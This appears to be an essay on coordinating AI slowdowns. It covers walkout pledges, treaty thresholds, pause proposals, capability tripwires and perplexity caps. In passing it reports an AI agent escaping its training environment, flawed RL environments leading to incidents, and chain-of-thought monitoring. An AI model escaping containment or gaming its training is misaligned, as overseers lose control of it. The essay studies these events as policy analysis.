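Employees' signatures are harder to verify than companies'. The site has to confirm that a signer works at a particular lab without alerting the employer, and the author doubts there is a risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The survey has a similar problem. It would probably also need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner.

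The main benefit of an assurance contract is that signers lose nothing if the pledge fails, and a leak of their names would undo it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a leak, which would cost them $1 million in lost pay and prospects. Signing then has an expected cost of $20,000 even if the walkout never happens. Under Tabarrok's rule, the failure bonus must exceed the cost of agreeing, so the sponsor would have to offer each signer more than $20,000. The sponsor would also need a way to pay signers without learning their names.

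If the walkout happened, signers could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Foreign staff could also lose their right to stay in the country. In the United States, holders of the H-1B work visa who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the country's top AI researchers were educated elsewhere. Researchers at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond dismissal, and the author asks whether the pledge would still be worthwhile without them. A failure bonus would not help with these problems, because it is paid only when nobody walks out. Money for wages, lawyers and visa help during the walkout would be more useful.

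It is also unclear how much a walkout would slow the labs. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The proposal's author thought the labs still needed their staff but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect. The same commenter estimated that the labs just behind the leaders trailed by two to five months, so a year-long walkout would achieve little unless those labs' employees joined it.

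Recent protests at Google suggest that an employer may not change its plans just because many employees object. More than 600 employees signed an open letter opposing the Pentagon's use of Google's models on classified networks (Fortune, 2026), but the company made the deal. Nolan (2026) points out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff had more leverage in an earlier dispute over military work, when management reversed course. But a letter is much weaker than a walkout, and these signers had not promised to stop work.

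The proposal's author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had launched it or a similar pledge by lab staff to stop work if enough colleagues did. Even on the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which required no action from anyone, 267 of the first 1,134 listed signatories withheld their names. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on the general public to walk out on 20 October, regardless of how many others joined.

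A union drive at Meta comes closer to a working threshold among staff. One of the organisers told Tech Policy Press that they needed 500 people to sign up to gain recognition as a union, and had "a good number" after a few weeks. Recognition would not commit anyone to stop work on AI, but it could let employees negotiate strike pay and protection from dismissal before anyone asked them to walk out.

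## Treaties that take effect once enough states join

Governments rarely want to take on a burdensome duty before they know who else will, so most multilateral treaties have an entry threshold, the number or kind of parties that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. After signing, which does not normally bind a state to the treaty's main duties, each state ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament, and deposits a document confirming this with an agreed record-keeper. Once the deposits meet the threshold, the treaty takes effect after a short delay, but only for the states that have ratified.

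A treaty that takes effect once enough states join is close to an assurance contract between governments, except that few treaties set a deadline for reaching the required number. A state that ratifies can wait decades for the treaty to take effect because one more state is needed.

### Counting states, shares or names

Four well-known treaties set their thresholds in different ways.

| Treaty | Entry threshold | Outcome |
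|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 ratifications, from parties with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | In force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed; every UN member had joined by 2009 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force in February 2005, without the United States |
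| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | 55 ratifications, from parties with at least an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | In force in November 2016, less than 11 months after adoption |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by all 44 states named in an annex, which had nuclear power or research reactors | Still not in force |

A simple count of states would have been little use in any of these treaties. If the Montreal Protocol had required only that eleven countries join, eleven small ones that made no ozone-destroying chemicals could have brought it into force and bound themselves to a sacrifice that didn't protect the ozone layer. Counting each state's share of the problem prevents this, but it also lets some states block the treaty. If a treaty needs a share *t* of the total, any state or group of states with more than 1 − *t* can keep it out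 of force by not joining.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how the power to block a treaty can shift between states. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's emissions. The United States, with 36.1 percent, could not block it alone. But after the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17.4 percent, because the remaining countries had only 46.5 percent between them. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for it to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin publicly linked the two.

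The test ban treaty gave each of the 44 states it names a veto over its entry into force. Several nuclear powers had insisted on this because none wanted to stop testing while a rival carried on. India had already said it would not sign, and objected to being on the list. At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 still had no ratification in force, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some value, as only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in its first 25 years. But on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

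An AI treaty would most obviously count shares of computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset and China about 15 percent. If those shares held worldwide, a copy of the Paris threshold would let the treaty start without China. Only a threshold above 85 percent would make China's ratification necessary. The parties would also have to agree on each other's capacity, which is much harder to establish than past sales of refrigerants, and a state with secret data centres would be undercounted. It seems simpler to require ratification by the United States and China by name and count shares only for the rest.

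Naming states brings back the problem of the test ban treaty, but drafters can limit it with a waiver. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set a very demanding entry threshold but allowed any state that had ratified to waive it for itself. The treaty then took effect among the states that had waived, in 1969, decades before all the region's governments had joined. An AI treaty could combine these devices:

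"This treaty takes effect 30 days after ratification by the United States, China and enough other states that the parties together hold 90 percent of the computing capacity listed in the annex. If this has not happened within 18 months, any state that has ratified may waive the condition, and the treaty will then apply among the states that have waived it."

The waiver lets willing states begin without the holdouts, and it removes the fear that one refusal will waste years of negotiation. It also weakens the pressure on holdouts, which can hope the others will pause without them.

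### What happens when a member leaves

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text says otherwise. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force for everybody else. Remaining bound after another country leaves is tolerable in a climate treaty, because one country's cuts are useful even if another makes none, but it would be much less tolerable for a state that paused AI development only because its main rival had paused.

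The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states, handles this better. Each member promises to give its votes in the electoral college, the body that formally elects the president, to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The compact takes effect once its members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, a majority. Until then, a state that has passed the compact into law keeps choosing its electors the old way, so it gives up nothing by joining early. By the end of 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had joined, with a total of 209 votes.

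Even after it takes effect, the compact governs a presidential election only if its members still hold a majority on 20 July of that year. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next president has qualified. Members therefore know in advance whether the rule applies, and no state can leave after seeing the polls. A pause agreement could similarly require the parties to confirm, on a fixed date every six months, that all the named states are still members. If one has left, the others are released, much as the removal procedure releases a lab whose condition has failed.

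### The theory of minimum participation

Economists have studied why states join treaties whose benefits they could get without joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett examined which treaties can survive if no authority can force states to join or stay. He concluded that such treaties often attract few members when cooperation would bring large gains.

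In a simple model with ten identical states, a state that pauses lowers its own payoff by 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state that pauses alone loses 3 overall, but if all ten pause, each gains 15.

If the members of a treaty pause whenever doing so benefits them as a group, the treaty ends up with three members. Each of the three gains 1 (6 in benefits minus the 5 it gives up by pausing). If one left, the other two would be worse off pausing, so they would stop and every state would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth member would gain 3, but it could get 6 by leaving, because the other three would keep pausing without it. With three members, the ten states together gain 45, instead of the 150 they would gain if all of them paused.

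If the treaty takes effect only once all ten states join, no state is tempted to stay out, as in the five-lab example, and each gains 15. If the threshold is seven, exactly seven states join, and each member gains 9 while each outsider gains 14.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, 2009) models states that first choose a treaty's participation threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In this model, states can all agree on a threshold even when some do not intend to sign, because outsiders also benefit when the threshold makes others cooperate. The resulting treaty can still leave some states out.

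A high threshold is weak because it relies on a threat that the members may not want to carry out. If nine of the ten states have ratified and one refuses, the nine would gain 13 each by going ahead anyway, and the holdout would get 18. A government that expects the others to amend the treaty and go ahead without it therefore has good reason to refuse. If every government reasons this way, the threshold achieves nothing.

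The threat to call off the pause is more believable when a holdout could ruin it for everyone else. If one state with a leading AI lab could make the pause worthless by racing, the other nine would each lose 5 by pausing without it, so they would not want to proceed. If a state had no prospect of building frontier models, the others would go ahead whether or not it joined. The threshold should therefore include all the states that could spoil a pause, and only those.

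Experiments suggest that fairness also matters. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund had players choose a participation requirement and then decide whether to join. Players who cared only about their own earnings should have chosen the most efficient requirement and met it. Some instead demanded more members than was efficient or blocked a coalition that would have left somebody out, as though they disliked letting others benefit for free. Governments might do the same if a treaty allowed a rich country to stay outside.

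Cadsby and Maynes's all-or-nothing groups failed in most rounds even with refunds, which shows how often thresholds can be missed. If every student had tossed a coin to decide whether to contribute, a group would have succeeded about 62 percent of the time. Governments have one advantage over those students. They ratify publicly and one after another, so the last state needed knows that its decision will settle the matter, as Russia did in 2004.

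### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals would use states' participation to slow AI, though none sets a numerical threshold for entry into force like those above. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Forethought, a research organisation, has published a rougher plan for a short American pause and an international convention.

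| Proposal | Who must take part | What starts the slowdown | What makes it bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The United States and China | A finding that a model poses unacceptable risk | A treaty that each state enforces at home |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, with others joining later | The agreement itself, without any further finding | A treaty, backed by control of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
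| Forethought's plan | Only the United States | A panel's finding that very rapid AI progress has begun | An American promise made in advance |

Scholefield and colleagues think the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would be effective only if the United States and China were parties, but they do not specify how many other states must ratify. Civilian and military models above a set amount of training compute would need audits, and government AI safety institutes would examine them during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states that had joined would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike several earlier proposals, this one has no exemption for an international laboratory.

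The treaty would therefore burden its members relatively little until an institute found something alarming. That could make it easier to join than an immediate ban, since a government that doubts the danger can expect never to have to pause. But the same government may resist pausing if an institute does report a danger, and the proposal leaves room to dispute whether the institute's findings require a pause. It calls for the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but requires a pause only if they determine that it does. Tests will often provide too little evidence for either conclusion.

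It is also unclear whose finding counts. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. If the United States and China each had to accept the other's findings about the other's models, each government could stop its own developers but not its rival's. The treaty needs a rule for disagreements, such as letting either country's institute order a pause in both countries. That rule would reassure each side about the other, but would also let either side halt its rival on a pretext.

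MIRI's draft treats the danger as already established, so it would ban large training runs and some research from the day it took effect. The bans would last, possibly for decades, until conditions such as a long record of success in making AI systems safe had been met. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles mentions no entry threshold. In practice, the agreement could not work without both the United States and China. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, every council decision would need both, and inspectors from both would have to approve any large training run still allowed.

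Other states would join on less equal terms. Unless the council added members, the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves and bind everyone else. The two countries would also pay for the agreement's regular budget. States that joined could keep their AI chips under supervision and use them for permitted purposes, while those that stayed out would be denied chips and the equipment to make them. Outsiders could also face sanctions or even military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the UN, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear inspections.

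The Montreal Protocol is a milder precedent for treating outsiders this way. Its members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its taking effect. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership. The restrictions coordinated states' expectations and also changed their payoffs, because a state outside the treaty lost trade whatever its view of the ozone layer. Scholefield and colleagues likewise consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining an AI treaty.

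Forethought's plan would put the pause before the treaties, reversing the usual order. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month once AI progress became explosively fast. A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had come, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the problems it was about to create, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

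The American pause thus depends only on the level of danger, and no other country can veto it by refusing to join. Participation determines only which countries get a seat. Forethought argues that the United States could pause on these terms as long as its lead was comfortably longer than a month. It might even gain, because rivals that expected a say in the outcome would have less reason to steal its technology or attack its data centres. If the lead were only a few weeks, the plan would fail for the same reason that individual labs are reluctant to pause alone.

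Little would hold the United States to its promise when the moment came. Forethought suggests that machine learning researchers could form a union whose members would stop their research at that point unless the government kept its word. The union would face the same difficulties as the conditional walkout. Treaties drafted during the convention's one month would also probably not be binding when the month ended. The Paris Agreement took almost 11 months to enter into force, which was fast for a treaty of its size. Governments would have to extend the pause or agree to apply the new rules provisionally while their parliaments considered them.

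A commenter on the plan pointed out that a panel might declare the explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never came while slower dangers built up. But the commenter also thought countries might promise more if they believed the explosion would never happen.

### Whether outsiders would race ahead

The most common objection to all such treaties is that reckless developers would overtake the cautious ones who stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps two years. In a separate reply to the objection, MIRI also accepts that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, that companies there could undercut those that obeyed it, and that members might secretly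 send work abroad.

MIRI answers that outsiders would not have the chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three Korean and American companies supply most of a crucial kind of memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off everyone else. Chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out or become obsolete, and members would stop outsiders from renting computing power inside it.

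This is persuasive for the first few years. Suppose a state outside the treaty had 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, very large by the standards of 2025, would take it eight years. But Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the state could get the same result in 36 days. Progress would probably be slower if the treaty stopped most of the world's researchers from contributing, but even if each threefold gain took two years, the run would take only about 11 months. Controlling chips would therefore delay such a state, but the length of the delay depends on whether the ban on research also works.

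The reply also assumes that China is in the coalition. China is trying to build the entire supply chain itself, and although MIRI describes its progress as slow, a Western coalition could not count on denying it chips for as long as a pause might need to last. The United States makes this harder by restricting chip exports to China to stay ahead, which gives China a strong reason to become self-sufficient. Amodei wants the United States to keep those controls firmly in place while it pursues coordination on safety with China. It can do both for a while, but every Chinese factory that replaces a foreign supplier makes a later agreement harder to enforce. If China did join, it would presumably want the controls relaxed in return.

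### US-China talks and the G20

The United States and China, the two governments whose participation matters most, are talking about AI, but not about a mutual pause. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

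On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the contacts as technical conversations with nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

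Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But on the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought could strain the wider truce between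 the countries.

On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, there was no public report of the dialogue's outcome.

These contacts resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their proposed agreement. The two countries would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI, then add secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel is a modest version of one of these steps, but the governments have announced nothing like the disclosures or the advance notice.

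Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, is trying a broader route through that group of major economies, which includes both the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a Manchester Compact on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that his government is putting this ahead of a domestic AI law. None of the three measures would require anyone to slow down, though incident reports and independent checks could later provide evidence for a trigger.

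Even this may be too much for Washington. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Trump had already rejected global AI rules when Burnham promoted the idea at the UN in September. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has a tight timetable and must overcome American reservations. Such a coalition can start without the United States or China. That would be a reasonable beginning for incident reporting, but a pause on those terms would leave out the two countries most able to spoil it.

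## Capability tests as the trigger

Parties that agree to slow down together must still decide what triggers the obligation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each tried to use capability tests to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The simplest promise based on such tests is the if-then commitment, which binds a developer regardless of what its rivals do.

### Karnofsky's example of weapons advice

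Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt them. As an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he supposes that a future model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would enable far more people to make such weapons.

The commitment takes effect when a model reaches a tripwire capability, here the ability to coach a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer must then ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo its training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky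 expects this to mean pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can all accept a promise triggered by capability tests. Those who expect the danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing.

The testing is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can instead have novices carry out similar laboratory steps with something harmless. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials like this, in which novices attempt the core steps with and without the model. These trials are slow and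 expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

A quiz is deliberately easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on it is very unlikely to be a useful adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model is one, so the quiz is informative only while models keep failing it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this period may be nearly over. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit, and they are running out of tests hard enough to show this. Once a model has passed all the quick tests, its developer has to run the slow trial or act as though the model has the capability.

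### Why separate promises do not add up to a slowdown

By mid-2024 the three companies had published policies resembling Karnofsky's example, and sixteen companies had announced they intended to write one. Even if every company had kept its word, they might never have slowed down together.

Suppose labs A, B and C each promise to stop when their own models show the weapons capability, and to resume once they have adequate safeguards. A's model reaches that tripwire in March, B's in June and C's in September, and each lab needs two months to build the safeguards. All three keep their promises, but each stops alone while the other two continue. Stopping alone had a payoff of 0 in the earlier games. A lab that foresees this has a reason to set its tripwire high, or to change the promise before it takes effect.

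The companies had also made different promises. In 2024 OpenAI's framework ruled out further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Google's framework left safeguards to be chosen case by case, and let the company adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, instead of putting development on hold.

Each company can also influence its own test results. Karnofsky notes that a model that seems harmless in testing may show a dangerous capability if somebody prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Finding such a capability takes skilled staff and time, and the company then has to stop development, so it would be tempted to test less thoroughly.

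Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a promise of this kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and required stricter precautions at each level. The third level, ASL-3, covered models that could substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic's first tests for it concerned biological weapons. At that level, the company had to take strong measures against misuse and make its model weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive even for governments to steal. It promised to pause deployment and development if it could not meet these requirements in time. The policy had some effect before any pause was due. Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

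In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and by June its offer to pause depended on its rivals. The change is understandable if Favaro and Clark are right about how little a lone pause achieves. But the original promise mattered only if rivals kept going, so withdrawing it because they kept going removes most of its value. Rivals also learn that any later promise of the same kind may last only until it becomes hard to keep. They could rely more on a conditional promise with a closing date and a judge than on either version.

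Anthropic still slows down by choice. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular security incident. The delay may well make the model safer, but it doesn't commit any other lab to anything.

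### Stopping several labs after one failed test

Coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett's scheme from 2023, connects the promises. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, divide it into five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training it and delays any further runs it had scheduled. It also withholds the model from users, does the same with similar models, and stops publishing related research.
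3. The other developers learn of the failure, either from the first developer or through a third party such as a shared auditor. They pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Everyone resumes work only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers must also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do this if they have published the weights, so Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not release the weights of frontier models.

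OpenAI recently took something close to the second step without the third. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that it described the competitive disadvantage as real. No agreement required any other lab to stop. Under coordinated pausing, its rivals would have paused similar work, so OpenAI would have been at less of a disadvantage.

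Developers should be more willing to report a failure if their competitors must pause too, but this also gives a lab that is behind a reason to report one just to slow the others. If only the most advanced models count as similar, that lab could report a failure in its largest model, halt the leaders and keep improving its smaller models. An outside auditor should therefore confirm the failure before other developers have to stop. Using an auditor might also reduce the risk that competition law treats the pause as collusion.

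In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The respondents didn't have to define "sufficiently", which made it easier to agree. Alaga and Schuett don't define it either, but they say the threshold must be high enough to make pauses rare and low enough to catch models that could do severe harm.

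They also leave "similar" undefined. They suggest architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but each has a drawback. Two models with different architectures may have the same dangerous skill, so a rule based on design could let a rival continue by pointing to a technical difference. Applying the rule would also require labs to reveal design secrets to somebody. Size and computing power are easier to compare, but a more efficient lab can reach the same capability with less of both. If the definition is too narrow, only the lab that failed stops, but if it is too broad, every failure halts nearly all frontier work and labs will resist joining.

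Defining similarity by performance would work better. Suppose a model scores 62 on a shared test of dangerous skills, where 60 or above is a failure, and four rivals' best models score 58, 55, 41 and 30. A rule that counts every model within ten points would stop the first two rivals and leave the others free to work up to a score of 52. The rule still wouldn't cover models that rivals have yet to train. To cover those, the agreement needs a measure that is comparable across labs and predicts how capable a model will be before anyone has tested it for particular dangers.

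### The search for a shared yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a candidate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity.

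A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its surprise at that token is −ln *p*. A confident correct guess produces a surprise near zero, and a confident wrong guess produces a large one. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average surprise per token over a text that the model has not seen in training:

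log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the range as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and accepts that developers may not be testing for them today.

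The window is a forecast of where new dangers may appear, and Pachocki has not proposed it as the limit. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

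Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Constantin, they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They backed perplexity as the measure but did not give a number for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

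The main advantage of a general measure such as perplexity over Karnofsky's tripwire is that it could catch a danger nobody had thought to test for. But it wouldn't show what the danger is. Two models with the same score might differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens, so a perplexity limit can supplement specific tests but can't replace them.

#### The same prediction, two different scores

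Labs divide text into tokens differently, which changes the per-token score even when the models predict equally well. Suppose labs X and Y test their models on the same 1,000-character passage, and both models give it the same probability. Their total surprise is the same, but Y's software cuts the passage into 30 percent more tokens, so Y's model has lower average surprise per token.

| | Lab X | Lab Y |
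|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 325 |
| Total surprise | 225 | 225 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Surprise per character | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A common limit of 0.70 per token would stop Y but leave X far from the limit, even though neither model is better. The same problem could affect the leading companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that the correction is not hard, and dividing by characters instead of tokens does fix the problem in this example.

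The labs must also measure loss on the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers could compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could prepare a shared test text fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a lab that had seen it could train its model to do better or worse on it.

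#### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them.

The largest problem with a perplexity limit is that developers train a model in two stages, and perplexity measures progress only in the first. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on its results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5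 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own figures also support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, despite being almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading labs' private models behave the same way, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially once a limit pushes every lab to look for gains elsewhere.

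Kaplan also objects that labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining alone could slow progress while making each new model more dangerous.

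His remaining objection is that a lab could very easily evade the limit by changing its training to worsen the score without making the model worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or training goal was meant to evade the limit.

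A score can mislead even if no lab cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions with 99.9 percent confidence and gets nine right. Its one mistake raises its average surprise to 0.69. Another model answers with 80 percent confidence and gets eight right, but its average surprise is only 0.50, so it appears to be the better predictor. This matters less over a long text, but an agreement should not treat a difference of 0.01 between two labs' scores as decisive.

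Larsen and colleagues nonetheless think a cap would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect the standard to improve with use, and see its gaps as reasons to add other limits. They worry more about overhang, the build-up of better training methods that a lab discovers during the cap but doesn't use. Those methods could produce a sudden jump in capabilities if the cap ends or somebody breaks it, and anyone who stole them could use them at any time. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, calls capability limits a fundamentally bad way to pace AI and would rather cap computing power.

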